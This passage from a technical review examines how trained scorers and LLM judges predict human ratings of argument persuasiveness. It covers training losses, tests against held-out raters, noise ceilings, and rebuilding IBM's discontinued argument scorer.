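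Another option is to predict the answers of groups, such as age or gender groups. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned language models on information about individual raters. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), this worked better than using the text alone, but not because of the demographic details. A detailed description may simply help a model recognise a particular rater.

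A scorer could also predict the spread of answers. For yes-or-no questions the average already does this, since a score of 0.5 means half the raters said yes. On Pauli and colleagues' six-point scale, the scorer would have to predict the share of raters choosing each point, which would distinguish answers of +3, +1 and −1 from three answers of +1.

All these approaches need each rater's individual answers, which researchers often don't publish. Romberg and colleagues found them for only 24 of 103 argument quality datasets, and 45 datasets came with no information about who the raters were.

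### Two recent systems

In *A Multi-persona Framework for Argument Quality Assessment*, Jin, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried to represent different viewpoints without data on real raters. Their system generates four personas suited to the argument, then scores it from each persona's viewpoint and averages the scores. For an argument about legalising cannabis, the score was 0.80 from a "legal scholar" and 0.71 from an "economist". The average of all four was 0.763, close to the human score of 0.755.

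On test topics from IBM's collection, the system's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.641 with the weighted averages, a small improvement over 0.620 for a version without personas. We can learn little about real disagreement from this result, because the researchers had no separate ratings for each persona and trained all the personas on the same weighted average. There is no evidence that the "economist" persona scores arguments as economists would.

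*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a reply on Change My View will change the original poster's mind, using a profile drawn from that person's earlier Reddit posts. With Llama-3.3-70B as the predictor, adding the profile raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.47. But F1 depends on how readily a model predicts success, and the chance that the model would rank a successful reply above an unsuccessful one rose only from 65 to 68 per cent. With GPT-4o mini, that chance fell slightly. The paper predicts changes of view rather than ratings of quality, so it is only indirect evidence about modelling raters.

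### Why ranking still needs one number

In practice, though, a ranking needs a single order. The system Hackenburg and colleagues built, for example, must send one of twelve candidate replies, so it can't send a different one to each imagined rater. Even Jin and colleagues average across their personas at the end.

A combined ranking can also be stable even when individual judgements vary, as in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, which collected 42 judgements for each pair of debaters. The researchers fitted separate rankings by age, gender and political leaning, which they could do only because they had kept each person's answers.

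Researchers can predict ratings for each person or group separately and combine the predictions only when they need a ranking. Suppose one group of readers would give argument X 0.9 and another would give it 0.3, while both would give argument Y 0.6. With equal weights, the arguments tie at 0.6. If the weights instead match the intended audience, X wins by 0.72 to 0.60 when 70 per cent of readers belong to the first group, and loses by 0.48 to 0.60 when only 30 per cent do. Weighting by kappa also gives some raters more influence than others, but it bases the weights on how much raters agree with each other, which may have little to do with who will read the argument.

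## Model designs and training objectives

Once researchers have a training target, they need a model and a loss, which is a formula for how wrong the model's predictions are. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. The choice of model and loss determines whether the scorer takes one text or two as input and how its scores can be used.

### Scoring one argument at a time

Gretz and colleagues joined each topic and argument into one input, with a marker between them, and fine-tuned BERT to output a single number. A sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, put the output on the same scale as the panel's scores. The loss is squared error:

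loss = (prediction − target)²

Under squared error, if the target is 0.9, a prediction of 0.8 has a loss of 0.01 and a prediction of 0.6 has a loss of 0.09, so an error three times as large produces nine times the loss. Squared error also favours cautious predictions. If a model can't distinguish between two arguments with targets of 0.9 and 0.5, it minimises the loss by predicting 0.7 for both.

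The researchers trained on 49 topics, used 7 more to decide when to stop, and tested on the remaining 15. They compared six ways of predicting the weighted-average scores:

| Method | What it uses | Pearson r |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of characters | 0.21 |
| Bag of words | The 1,000 most common words, ignoring order | 0.32 |
| LSTM | Words in order, with pretrained word vectors | 0.44 |
| BERT, frozen | BERT's existing features, with a small trained network on top | 0.48 |
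| BERT, fine-tuned | The argument, with all of BERT's weights retrained | 0.51 |
| BERT, fine-tuned with topic | The argument and its topic | 0.52 |

Length is slightly predictive, even though all the arguments were short. Knowing which words appear adds 0.11. The LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text word by word, adds another 0.12. It uses both word order and word meanings learned from other text, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped.

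BERT's pretraining on large amounts of text adds 0.04 and fine-tuning adds 0.03. To see what fine-tuning had changed, the researchers examined BERT's internal representation of the word "people" in ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring arguments. Grouping these representations by similarity barely separated the good arguments from the bad before fine-tuning (0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match), but the figure rose to 0.31 afterwards. The researchers call this example anecdotal, but it suggests that the model had come to represent the same word differently in better arguments.

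Adding the topic improved the correlation by only 0.01. This is surprising because relevance was the aspect of quality that differed most between the best and worst arguments. Perhaps most arguments already make their topic obvious.

A correlation of 0.52 means that the scorer accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation in the panel's scores. The correlation rises to 0.71 to 0.73 on the top and bottom tenths of the test arguments, but this is weak evidence that the scorer is especially good at judging extremes, because dropping the middle of a range raises the correlation of almost any reasonable scorer. The result does suggest that the scorer is more useful for filtering out bad arguments than for ordering middling ones.

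These models are now mainly of historical interest. Jin and colleagues' 2025 system reached 0.620 on test topics from the same collection even without its personas, probably because it used a newer language model. Pointwise regression is still in use, however. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested three open reward models trained on pointwise ratings to score the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Each was built on a language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters (learned weights).

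### Comparing two texts in one pass

Pauli and colleagues' scorer takes two texts together as input and outputs a number from −3 to 3 for how much more persuasive the first text's language is than the second's. The loss is again squared error. Swapping the texts should flip the sign, so if A scores 1.2 against B, B should score −1.2 against A.

The model's architecture does not guarantee that reversing the order of a pair will flip the sign of its score. The researchers therefore include every pair in the training data twice, once in each order, with opposite targets. They also score each new pair in both orders, flip the sign of the second score and average the two.

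Suppose the correct score for A against B is +0.4, but the model shifts every score by 0.6 in favour of the second text. With A first, it outputs −0.2, which wrongly favours B. With B first, it outputs −1.0, which becomes +1.0 when the sign is flipped. The average of −0.2 and +1.0 is +0.4, the correct score. The shift cancels completely only if it is equally strong in both orders.

LLM judges can favour an argument because of its position. When Labruna and colleagues asked LLMs to compare two Change My View replies directly, the models tended to favour the second reply whatever it said. Paraphrasing the replies several times didn't help, so the researchers had the models score each reply separately. Ocampo and colleagues found that two of their twelve judges, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, chose argument B more often than A with every type of prompt. A trained scorer could learn the same bias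 if the better text came second more often in its training data.

The model reads both texts together, which suits Pauli and colleagues' aim of measuring how far a rewrite strengthens or tones down an original. It also trains quickly, taking about 27 minutes per round of cross-validation on a single workstation. It is harder to use for ranking many texts, because comparing 12 candidate replies with each other takes 66 pairs, or 132 runs in both orders, whereas a pointwise scorer needs only 12. The results may also not form a consistent ranking, since the model could rate A above B, B above C and C above A.

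### Learning from wins and losses

A model can also learn from pairs while scoring each text separately. This is the usual way to train a reward model on preferences. The model gives text A a score s_A and text B a score s_B, and only the loss compares them:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

loss = −ln σ(s_winner − s_loser)

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with each score equal to the natural logarithm of an argument's strength. Strengths of 6 and 2 become scores of 1.79 and 0.69, and the gap of 1.10 still gives the stronger argument a 75 per cent chance of winning.

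| Winner's score minus loser's | Predicted chance of that result | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If raters preferred argument A to argument B and the model scores A 1.0 higher, it assigns that preference a probability of 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the model scores B 1.0 higher instead, the loss is 1.31. Widening a correct gap from 1.0 to 3.0 lowers the loss by only 0.26, so training changes the model most on the pairs it gets wrong.

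*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that this formula assumes each text has one fixed quality score. It also assumes that the gap that decides a comparison varies randomly around the difference between the two scores, following a bell-shaped logistic distribution.

Only gaps between scores affect the loss. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so training doesn't determine what a score of 0 means. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets the zero point by making the scores sum to zero, but zero is then only the average for that set of items. A score of 2 therefore can't show whether people would find an argument persuasive, and a rule such as "publish anything above 0.7" has no fixed meaning. On IBM's scale, by contrast, 0.7 means that most of the panel, weighted by reliability, would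 recommend the argument.

If raters compare arguments only within topics, the scores for each topic can be shifted by an arbitrary amount, so scores may not be comparable across topics. This matters when someone picks the best arguments from a collection covering many topics.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much worse a model performs when it is trained only on the differences between answers to the same prompt. They used chatbot answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Squared error on a group of answers to the same prompt splits into two parts, one for the differences between the answers and one for the group's average. They trained one version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on both parts and another on the differences alone. Each version then picked the top 30 per cent of all answers to 1,123 new prompts.

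The version trained only on differences was slightly better at comparing answers to the same prompt, getting 76.1 per cent of pairs right, against 75.3 per cent for the version also trained on prompt averages. But the answers it picked from the whole pool had an average rating 0.118 points lower, so selecting a model only on same-prompt comparisons would have led to the wrong choice for this job. A third version, trained with the averages shuffled between prompts, picked about as badly, so the improvement came from the correct averages.

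However, scores from models trained on pairs aren't arbitrary across prompts in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also subtracted each prompt's average score from the scores of six existing reward models, three of them trained on pairs. The selected answers got worse for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points, which should not have happened if the averages were meaningless. The largest drop was for a model trained on pairs. Such models probably learn general signs of a good answer that carry over from one prompt to another. All of this concerns helpfulness, and the effect could be larger or smaller for arguments.

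Comparing arguments across topics is one way to put the topics on a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both texts to answer the same prompt. It also shows that, if scores follow a normal distribution, texts from different prompts differ more on average, which should make the better one easier to pick. But raters would have to choose between, for example, a case for banning payday loans and a case against the death penalty, and their own opinions would affect the choice. Habernal and Gurevych avoided this problem by pairing arguments on the same side. Adding some pointwise ratings looks like a safer way to get a common scale.

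A model's design also has to suit the labels. Gretz and colleagues trained their pointwise model on scores derived from the 2016 pairs. Its Pearson correlation was close to that of the best earlier method (0.46 against 0.48), but its Spearman correlation was lower (0.62 against 0.69). Some of the earlier methods had learned from the pairs directly.

A reward model can be trained without this loss or pairs. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, built one by fine-tuning GPT-4o to predict belief change at each turn of a conversation.

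### Writing the score as text

A language model can also write its score as text. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models to read a topic, the debate so far and a reply, then generate a number between 0 and 1 that represents the reply's rescaled Change My View votes.

The model is trained with the ordinary language-model loss, which is −ln of the probability it assigns to each correct token (a word or piece of a word, here part of a number). This loss ignores numerical distance, so when the target is 0.7, it is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on 0.6 or on 0.1. Liu and colleagues also keep only the most likely output, which discards information about the model's certainty. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, working with open LLM judges, instead average the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. If a judge assigns a probability of 10 per cent to 2, 50 per cent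 to 3 and 40 per cent to 4, the most likely rating is 3 but the weighted average is 3.3.

Larger models predicted the votes somewhat better. In the Qwen3 family, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.64 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.67 with 1.7 billion, 0.70 with 4 billion and 0.71 with 8 billion. The choice of family mattered more than size, since Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters reached only 0.56. The gain from 4 billion to 8 billion can't be attributed to size alone, because the researchers retrained all the weights of the smaller models but trained only a small set of added weights in the largest.

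These correlations may be too high because of how Liu and colleagues split the data. They used an 8:1:1 ratio for the training, validation and test sets but don't describe separating these by topic, which IBM did. The dataset has 392,822 dialogues on 20,619 topics, or about 19 per topic, so a random split would put most test topics in the training data too. The dialogues also overlap, because each one is a path through a branching thread. They average 3.69 turns, or about 1.45 million in total, but contain only 722,812 different posts, so the average post appears in about two dialogues. A random split could therefore put the same reply, with the same votes, in both training and test data.

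The 0.71 also measures agreement with only more votes of the same kind. Better evidence comes from another part of the paper, where five graduate students with debating experience rated the persuasiveness of generated arguments from 1 to 3. The arguments came from two language models, each used with and without extra training and with and without instructions to use a particular strategy, for a total of eight set-ups. Across these set-ups, the students' average ratings and the scorer's average scores have a Spearman correlation of about 0.90.

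This is encouraging, since the students' ratings were not used to train the scorer. But there are only eight averages, and they are weak evidence of whether the scorer can judge single arguments. The extra training also used forum votes, and the students preferred its results, so votes seem to reflect something that experienced debaters value.

### Scoring named features

All these designs work directly from the text, which makes it hard to see why an argument got its score. An alternative is to rate the argument on a list of named features and train a small model to combine the ratings into a score.

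*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for a benchmark where LLMs make research decisions, such as predicting which direction in AI research will grow. Three annotators, each with a doctorate or working towards one, rated 1,200 answers from 1 to 7 on how willing they would be, as sceptical reviewers, to adopt the answer's decision. The scorer is trained to predict the average of their ratings.

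The researchers used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to train a separate model for each of four kinds of task. The inputs come from a list of 38 features, such as whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises (scored from 0 to 5) and whether the answer deals with the strongest likely objection. The model for forecasts uses only seven of the 38. None of the models takes the answer's length or the name of the LLM that wrote it as an input, so length can't raise a score directly, though longer answers may still score higher on some features.

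In cross-validation that kept all answers to the same task together, the predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.726 with the average ratings. They were off by 0.55 points on average and picked the higher-rated of two answers to the same task 82 per cent of the time. The annotators were unusually consistent, with an average correlation of 0.818 between pairs, probably partly because all seven points on the scale had detailed descriptions.

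Features make the score more transparent because someone can check whether a low-scoring answer lost points on feasibility or on its response to objections, and can dispute that judgement. They also make it easier to see what the score leaves out. No feature uses information about what happened later, and across 10,000 answers, predicted persuasiveness had a correlation of only 0.089 with how well the decisions matched later research.

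A feature-based model works only on the kind of text it was designed for. For example, one feature of the model for choosing where to publish is whether the answer discusses the candidate venues in parallel, which is useless for scoring an argument about payday loans. A new kind of text needs new features and new ratings, whereas IBM's model could at least score arguments on any topic. A feature-based model also can't account for anything missing from its list of features, such as a memorable phrase.

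When there are thousands of texts, an LLM usually scores the features. In one of Labruna and colleagues' systems, an LLM scores each reply from 1 to 10 on six persuasion strategies, such as attacking someone's reputation or oversimplifying. A small neural network then uses these scores to predict which of two replies changed the poster's mind. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) also relies on LLM ratings of features, but warns that they weren't checked against human ratings and may miss subtle emotional cues. Three of the five LLMs that Labruna and colleagues used were proprietary, and a scorer that uses a proprietary LLM still depends on a company's service for every text it scores.

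## Testing a scorer against people it has not seen

A scorer needs to be tested on ratings it wasn't trained on. Researchers usually hold back part of their data and report how well the scorer's predictions correlate with the ratings in it. What that correlation means depends on how the held-back data differ from the training data.

### New texts, new conditions and new raters

In the easiest test, researchers hold out a random sample of their rated arguments from training, so the test arguments share topics, sources and raters with the training arguments. A harder test also changes conditions such as the topic, the source or the language model that wrote the texts. The hardest test uses held-out raters, whose judgements played no part in training.

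| Scorer | New conditions in the test | New raters in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gretz and colleagues | 15 topics kept out of training | No, the same selected group of 600 |
| Pauli and colleagues | Each source, and one language model's texts, kept out in turn | No, the same 18 people |
| Tian and colleagues | New tasks | No, the same three annotators |
| Liu and colleagues | Arguments written by language models | Yes, five graduate students |

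Only Liu and colleagues tried new raters, and their result rests on eight averages.

Texts held out for testing can still closely resemble the training texts. For each topic in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model wrote 5,000 arguments in 20 branching runs, and arguments from the same run share some of their reasoning steps. The researchers trained models to predict argument quality on a random 60 per cent of the arguments and tested them on the rest, so arguments with shared steps ended up in both sets. They warn that the results apply only to new arguments from the same process.

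New topics can make a large difference to a scorer's accuracy. Gretz and colleagues also tried their design on SwanRank, an older collection in which people rated how easily they could interpret an argument. They trained on one topic and tested on another, measuring error on a scale where always guessing the average rating scores 1. A model trained on gun control had an error of 0.65 on gay marriage, but one trained on the death penalty had an error of 1.01 on evolution, slightly worse than guessing the average. Evolution may be a hard topic, since earlier models did poorly on it even when trained on it. Still, an average over all the test topics would hide the failure.

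### What leaks when the raters are the same

An average rating reflects tastes that most people share, tastes peculiar to one pool of raters, and chance. A scorer can't learn chance, but it can learn the pool's peculiar tastes, because the same people rate the training and test texts.

Suppose the person who rated about four in five of Pauli and colleagues' pairs found exclamation marks persuasive and gave an extra point to any text that contained one. With three raters per pair, that would move the target by a third of a point. The scorer would learn this preference from the training pairs and predict the test ratings better as a result, though other readers might find exclamation marks off-putting.

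This kind of leak can make the worse of two scorers look better. Suppose shared taste accounts for half the variation in the average ratings, the pool's own taste for a quarter and chance for a quarter. One scorer learns only the shared taste, and another learns the pool's taste as well. The new raters have equally strong tastes of their own, unrelated to those of the old pool. The correlations would then be:

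| What the scorer has learned | Test with the same raters | Test with new raters |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste only | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Shared taste and the pool's taste | 0.87 | 0.58 |

Nobody has measured how much of the variation in these datasets comes from the taste of the particular group of raters. It could be substantial, since Romberg and colleagues found large gaps between the average ratings of experts, students and crowd workers.

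### How the persuasive-language scorer did

In cross-validation, Pauli and colleagues' scorer reached a Spearman correlation of 0.845 on new texts, compared with 0.388 for length alone. Squaring these correlations shows that the scorer accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation in ranks and length for about 15 per cent.

The researchers left one source at a time, such as all the clickbait headlines, out of the training data and then tested the scorer on it. They did the same with the rewrites by Mixtral, one of the three language models that had produced the pairs. They compared the results with those for the same kinds of text in cross-validation and concluded that the scorer generalises well to every source and to Mixtral. The comparison was slightly biased against the scorer, which had less training data when a whole source was missing. But Mixtral had followed the same rewriting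 instructions as the other two models, so its texts were probably not very different from theirs.

The scorer's errors were fairly balanced overall, but when raters thought one text was far more persuasive than the other, it tended to predict a smaller gap than they reported. Training on squared error encourages these underestimates. A Spearman correlation can miss them because they needn't change the order of the pairs.

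A small extra test shows the same pattern. Pauli and colleagues had people rate pairs in which LLaMA3 had paraphrased a text without being told to make it more or less persuasive. The training data had no pairs of this kind. On average, the raters judged the original's language more persuasive by 1.13 points. The scorer predicted 0.77, in the right direction but about a third too small. The researchers don't say whether these raters were new.

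### The highest correlation a scorer could reach

Even a perfect scorer couldn't match a panel's average exactly, because raters disagree and the average partly depends on who was on the panel. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation with that average that any scorer could reach. For IBM's arguments, it can be estimated from the correlation of 0.42 between two random halves of each panel, with five raters in each half.

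The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with the number of raters. If one set of ratings has reliability r, meaning that it would correlate at r with another set like it, then k such sets combined have reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Two halves make a full panel, so k is 2 and the reliability of all ten raters is 0.84 / 1.42, or about 0.59. Two separate panels of ten would therefore correlate at about 0.59, with chance affecting both. A perfect scorer has no chance errors of its own, so chance affects only one side of the comparison and the ceiling is the square root:

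ceiling = √0.59 ≈ 0.77

IBM's best model reached 0.52, about two thirds of the ceiling. A later system by Jin and colleagues reached 0.641, about 83 per cent of the ceiling.

The same formula can also express the scorer's accuracy as a number of people. Working backwards gives a correlation of about 0.13 between two individual raters, close to their average kappa of 0.12. The average of six new raters from the same pool would then correlate with the ten-person average at about 0.52, so IBM's 2018-era model predicted that average about as well as a panel of six people would.

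These estimates assume that raters' chance errors are independent, that the two halves are equally reliable, and that the test topics are as easy to agree on as the whole collection. Gretz and colleagues point out that splitting the panels left them less data for estimating each rater's reliability. This may have lowered the 0.42, so the true ceiling could be somewhat higher. Most importantly, the ceiling is for raters from the same pool, where any shared taste counts as signal, so the ceiling for predicting other people could be lower.

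For Pauli and colleagues' scorer, a rougher calculation treats their alpha of 0.61 as the reliability of one rater. Three raters then have a reliability of about 0.82, which puts the ceiling at about 0.91. The scorer's 0.845 is 93 per cent of that ceiling, so there is little left to gain on this test. A new model that did slightly better might only have learned more about these 18 people.

### Easy comparisons

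A scorer looks better when the test leaves out the hard cases. Keeping only the top and bottom tenths of IBM's test arguments raises the model's correlation from 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.73, and the arithmetic effect of dropping the middle can explain nearly all of the rise.

Correlation depends on how large the scorer's errors are compared with the spread of the scores. Dropping the middle 80 per cent of arguments widens the spread without changing the errors. If a scorer's errors were equally large across the range of scores, a correlation of 0.52 on all arguments would rise on the top and bottom tenths to 0.69 with evenly spread panel scores, or to 0.74 with scores that followed a bell curve. IBM's figures fall within that range.

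Dropping pairs that divide the raters has a similar effect. Gretz and colleagues discarded 27 per cent of pairs for this reason in one of their checks on ways of combining ratings. A scorer that picked the winner in 80 per cent of the remaining pairs, but did no better than chance on the discarded ones, would be right on 72 per cent of all the pairs.

Pauli and colleagues kept pairs on which the raters disagreed, but the deliberate difference between the two texts often made the winner clear. Their correlation of 0.845 also combines picking the winner with judging the size of the gap. If each side won half the time, a scorer that always picked the winner but could not judge the size of the gap would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.87, so the 0.845 could come mostly from picking winners. The balanced errors suggest that the scorer does capture the size of the gap to some extent, and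 correlating the predicted and rated gaps without their signs would show how well.

### Comparing the scorer with length

The simplest check on a scorer is to compare it with length alone. Length is a weak predictor for IBM's short arguments, but it predicts the winner in 76 per cent of the cleaned 2016 pairs, so a scorer with 78 per cent accuracy on those pairs would add very little.

Length can matter even more when the labels come from LLM judges. *STATe-of-Thoughts* used LLMs to compare arguments on five topics, then tried to predict the resulting scores. When the arguments closely followed the planned steps, length alone explained 48 to 63 per cent of the variation in scores. Adding each argument's content and structure raised this to 73 to 80 per cent. A reader who saw only the second range would probably overestimate how much content and structure contributed.

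To separate length from other qualities, the researchers later compared arguments whose lengths differed by no more than five characters. A scorer could be tested against human raters on pairs matched in the same way. This test would be particularly useful for Pauli and colleagues' scorer, which gave GPT-4's rewrites much higher scores for persuasive language when they stopped asking GPT-4 to keep the rewrites close to the original length. The longer texts may use more persuasive language, but the scorer was trained only on pairs produced under the length instruction.

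### Comparing the scorer with a left-out rater

A correlation of 0.5 may be poor for one task and excellent for another, so it helps to know how well a person would do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test of whether a model can replace a human rater. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater, and measure how well this person's answers match those of the remaining raters on each item.
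2. Measure how well the model's answers match those of the same remaining raters.
3. Count how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts.
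5. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose four people compare two arguments and choose A, A, A and B, while the model chooses A. If the person who chose B is left out, the model wins because it agrees with all three of the others and that person agrees with none. If someone who chose A is left out, the model and that person agree with the other three equally well, so they tie.

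The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. Calderon and colleagues also define an average advantage probability, which is how often the model does at least as well as the left-out person, averaged over all raters. The best possible model always gives the majority's answer, or the average for numerical ratings, and has an advantage probability of 1. Scorers are usually trained to predict the average rating, so the measure suits them well.

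*STATe-of-Thoughts* used this approach to check an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, on arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each of the 288 participants chose the more persuasive argument in 10 pairs out of a pool of 50. The judge agreed with the majority on 72 per cent of pairs and had an advantage probability of 0.841. The researchers didn't use the full pass-or-fail test, because 10 pairs per person were too few to show whether the judge beat any one participant.

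The 0.841 is less impressive than it sounds, because ties count in the model's favour. The study's other figures allow rough estimates of how a coin toss or another participant would have scored. On average, 65 per cent of people chose the majority's argument. A coin toss would also choose it half the time, and would then do at least as well as any left-out person. The other half of the time, it would tie if the left-out person had also chosen the less popular argument, as about 35 per cent of people did. Its advantage probability is therefore about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35, or 0.67.

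| Who or what chooses | Advantage probability |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | about 0.67 |
| Another participant | about 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.841 |
| Always the majority's choice | 1.00 |

The researchers compare the judge's 72 per cent agreement with the majority to the 56 per cent agreement between two people. The fairer comparison is with the 65 per cent of people who agreed with the majority, because matching a majority is easier than matching one person. With only 50 pairs, the 72 per cent also has a margin of error of about 12 points. If the judge had agreed with the majority on three fewer pairs, its advantage probability would have been about 0.80. The study suggests that GPT-5-mini was roughly as good as another participant on this one topic, and perhaps slightly better.

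Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea in *AltRA-Test* for studies like this one, where different people rate different items. Their method draws three human ratings of each item, replaces one at random with the model's rating and measures how much disagreement changes. It repeats this on many resamples of the data. The model passes if disagreement rises by less than 10 per cent in at least 95 per cent of the samples.

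One of their 20 datasets was Anthropic's persuasion dataset, which has 1,313 items, each with three human ratings on a seven-level scale. Agreement among people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.31. Replacing one of the three ratings with an LLM's lowered alpha to between 0.01 and 0.18, and none of the eleven LLMs passed in the standard set-up. Alpha also falls when a judge is consistently harsher or more generous than people, so the LLMs may have ranked the items better than these figures suggest. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on the one favourable study of plastics.

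Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass it when agreement fell below 0.1. Agreement in the plastics study was only 0.118, but about 58 people judged each pair. By the Spearman-Brown formula, their combined preferences have a reliability of about 0.89, so the majorities are more trustworthy than the low agreement suggests.

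A fair test of a trained scorer needs an entirely new panel of raters. Leaving a rater out of the comparison doesn't remove that person's ratings from the training data, so a scorer tested on its own panel would already have learned from the person it is compared with and from the people its scores are meant to match. GPT-5-mini didn't have this problem because the researchers hadn't trained it on the participants' answers.

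### A minimum test

These cases suggest a basic test that a scorer should pass before anyone uses it in place of people:

1. Recruit people who rated none of the training data. Screen them with questions that have right answers, such as which side an argument supports. Don't select them for agreeing with the earlier raters.
2. Test at least 100 arguments or pairs, and preferably 200, from the setting where the scorer will be used. Include topics, sources and language models that are missing from the training data, and keep related versions of a text out of both sets.
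3. Choose the number of raters according to how much they disagree. Ten raters give a reliability of about 0.59 if they agree as little as IBM's did, while three give about 0.82 if they agree as much as Pauli and colleagues' did.
4. Sample the items at random and keep those that divide the raters. Results for clear cases can be reported separately.
5. Report the correlation alongside the noise ceiling for the new raters and the result for length alone. Also report whether the scores are too high, too low or too close together.
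6. Run the left-out-rater comparison on the new panel, and show how a coin toss and a typical rater would do.
7. Break the results down by topic and, where there are enough ratings, by group of raters. When Omar and colleagues tested LLMs on ratings of conversational safety, four passed with the whole panel, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups.

At about 14 pence per judgement, the rate in Pauli and colleagues' study, ten new ratings for each of 200 pairs would cost only about £280 before any platform fees.

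## Trained scorers compared with proprietary judges

A trained scorer can predict new raters' judgments well and still be a poor replacement for a company's judge if that judge predicts them better. The two also differ in price, where the texts are sent, and how long the service or model stays available. IBM's argument scorer is a useful first case because researchers had to replace it after IBM shut it down.

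### Rebuilding IBM's scorer

IBM let researchers use its scorer for free through an online service, as part of Project Debater, its system for debating people. Some researchers used it to pick good arguments for summaries, and others to help generate counter-arguments. But IBM never released the model's weights, so nobody outside the company could score new arguments with it after the service closed in May 2024. When Zelch and colleagues asked for access to the model, its developers pointed them to the original paper and the public ratings instead.

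Gretz and colleagues didn't say exactly which version of BERT they used, how many passes training made through the data, or whether the final model learned from the weighted averages or the MACE scores. So Zelch and colleagues assumed the most widely used version of BERT that fitted the description. They also added dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training, because it had helped in early trials. They trained models on both kinds of score, for one, two and three passes through the data.

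Two training passes worked best on average. The model trained on weighted averages then had a Pearson correlation of 0.536 with the panel's scores on IBM's test topics, compared with 0.52 for IBM's original. The model trained on MACE scores reached 0.533, compared with 0.53. A third pass lowered both correlations below 0.50. Judging by this test alone, both two-pass models performed about as well as IBM's.

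An earlier project provided a way to tell them apart. Before the service closed, the researchers had used it to score 1,133 sentences from debate websites, so they could compare those scores with their own.

| Rebuilt scorer's training target | Correlation with IBM's scores (r) | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted averages | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| MACE scores | 0.82 | 0.36 |

The first version differed from IBM's score by more than 0.2 on only 12 sentences, while the second scored almost every sentence too low. Zelch and colleagues concluded that IBM had probably used the weighted averages. The two versions performed equally well on the test set, but the second would have rejected many more arguments at a cutoff of 0.5. A laboratory that relies on a closed scorer should therefore save the scorer's output on a varied set of texts while the service still exists.

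The correlation of 0.90 shows that the new scorer behaves like the old one. It says much less about whether either agrees with people, because nobody asked people to rate those sentences. If the old scorer correlates with people at a, and the two scorers correlate with each other at b, then the new scorer's correlation with people must lie within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If IBM's scorer correlated with people at 0.52 on these sentences, as it did on its own test set, then a correlation of 0.90 between the two scorers (b) would allow the new scorer's correlation with people to be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.84. The true value is probably near 0.5, but the evidence for that comes from the original test set, which had human ratings. Shared mistakes also raise the correlation between the two scorers, just as shared successes do. Both had trouble recognising sentences that weren't arguments, probably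 because the training data contained none.

### Early comparisons on arguments

Zelch and colleagues replaced one trained scorer with another, but the proprietary judges most people want to replace today are prompted language models. Early evidence favoured trained scorers over prompted models by a wide margin.

In *Contextual Interaction for Argument Post Quality Assessment*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) compared a trained scorer with proprietary judges on IBM's test topics. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on about 21,000 of IBM's arguments. They also prompted two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, including the one then behind ChatGPT, with a few scored examples. RoBERTa's correlation with the panel's scores was 0.53, and changes to its training raised this to 0.56. ChatGPT's correlation was 0.13 when it scored arguments one at a time and 0.19 when it scored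 them in groups of ten, both lower than the 0.21 obtained by counting the characters in each argument.

ChatGPT's correlation fell from 0.13 to 0.09 when the prompt contained 30 examples instead of three. The researchers noticed that the models tended to repeat scores and text from the examples, which may explain the drop.

The models did better when they only had to pick the better of two arguments. The table shows how often each model chose the argument with the higher panel score, using 2,000 pairs for each size of gap between the two scores.

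| Gap between the panel's scores | ChatGPT, three examples | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.25 | 53% | 63% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 66% | 76% |
| Over 0.50 | 76% | 88% |

People may not do much better than RoBERTa's 63 per cent on close pairs. In Gretz and colleagues' check, new raters preferred the higher-scoring argument in 66 per cent of close pairs and 74 per cent of pairs in the middle row, even after pairs that split the raters were excluded. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different pairs, but it suggests that the trained scorer was already close to the highest accuracy the panel's scores could support.

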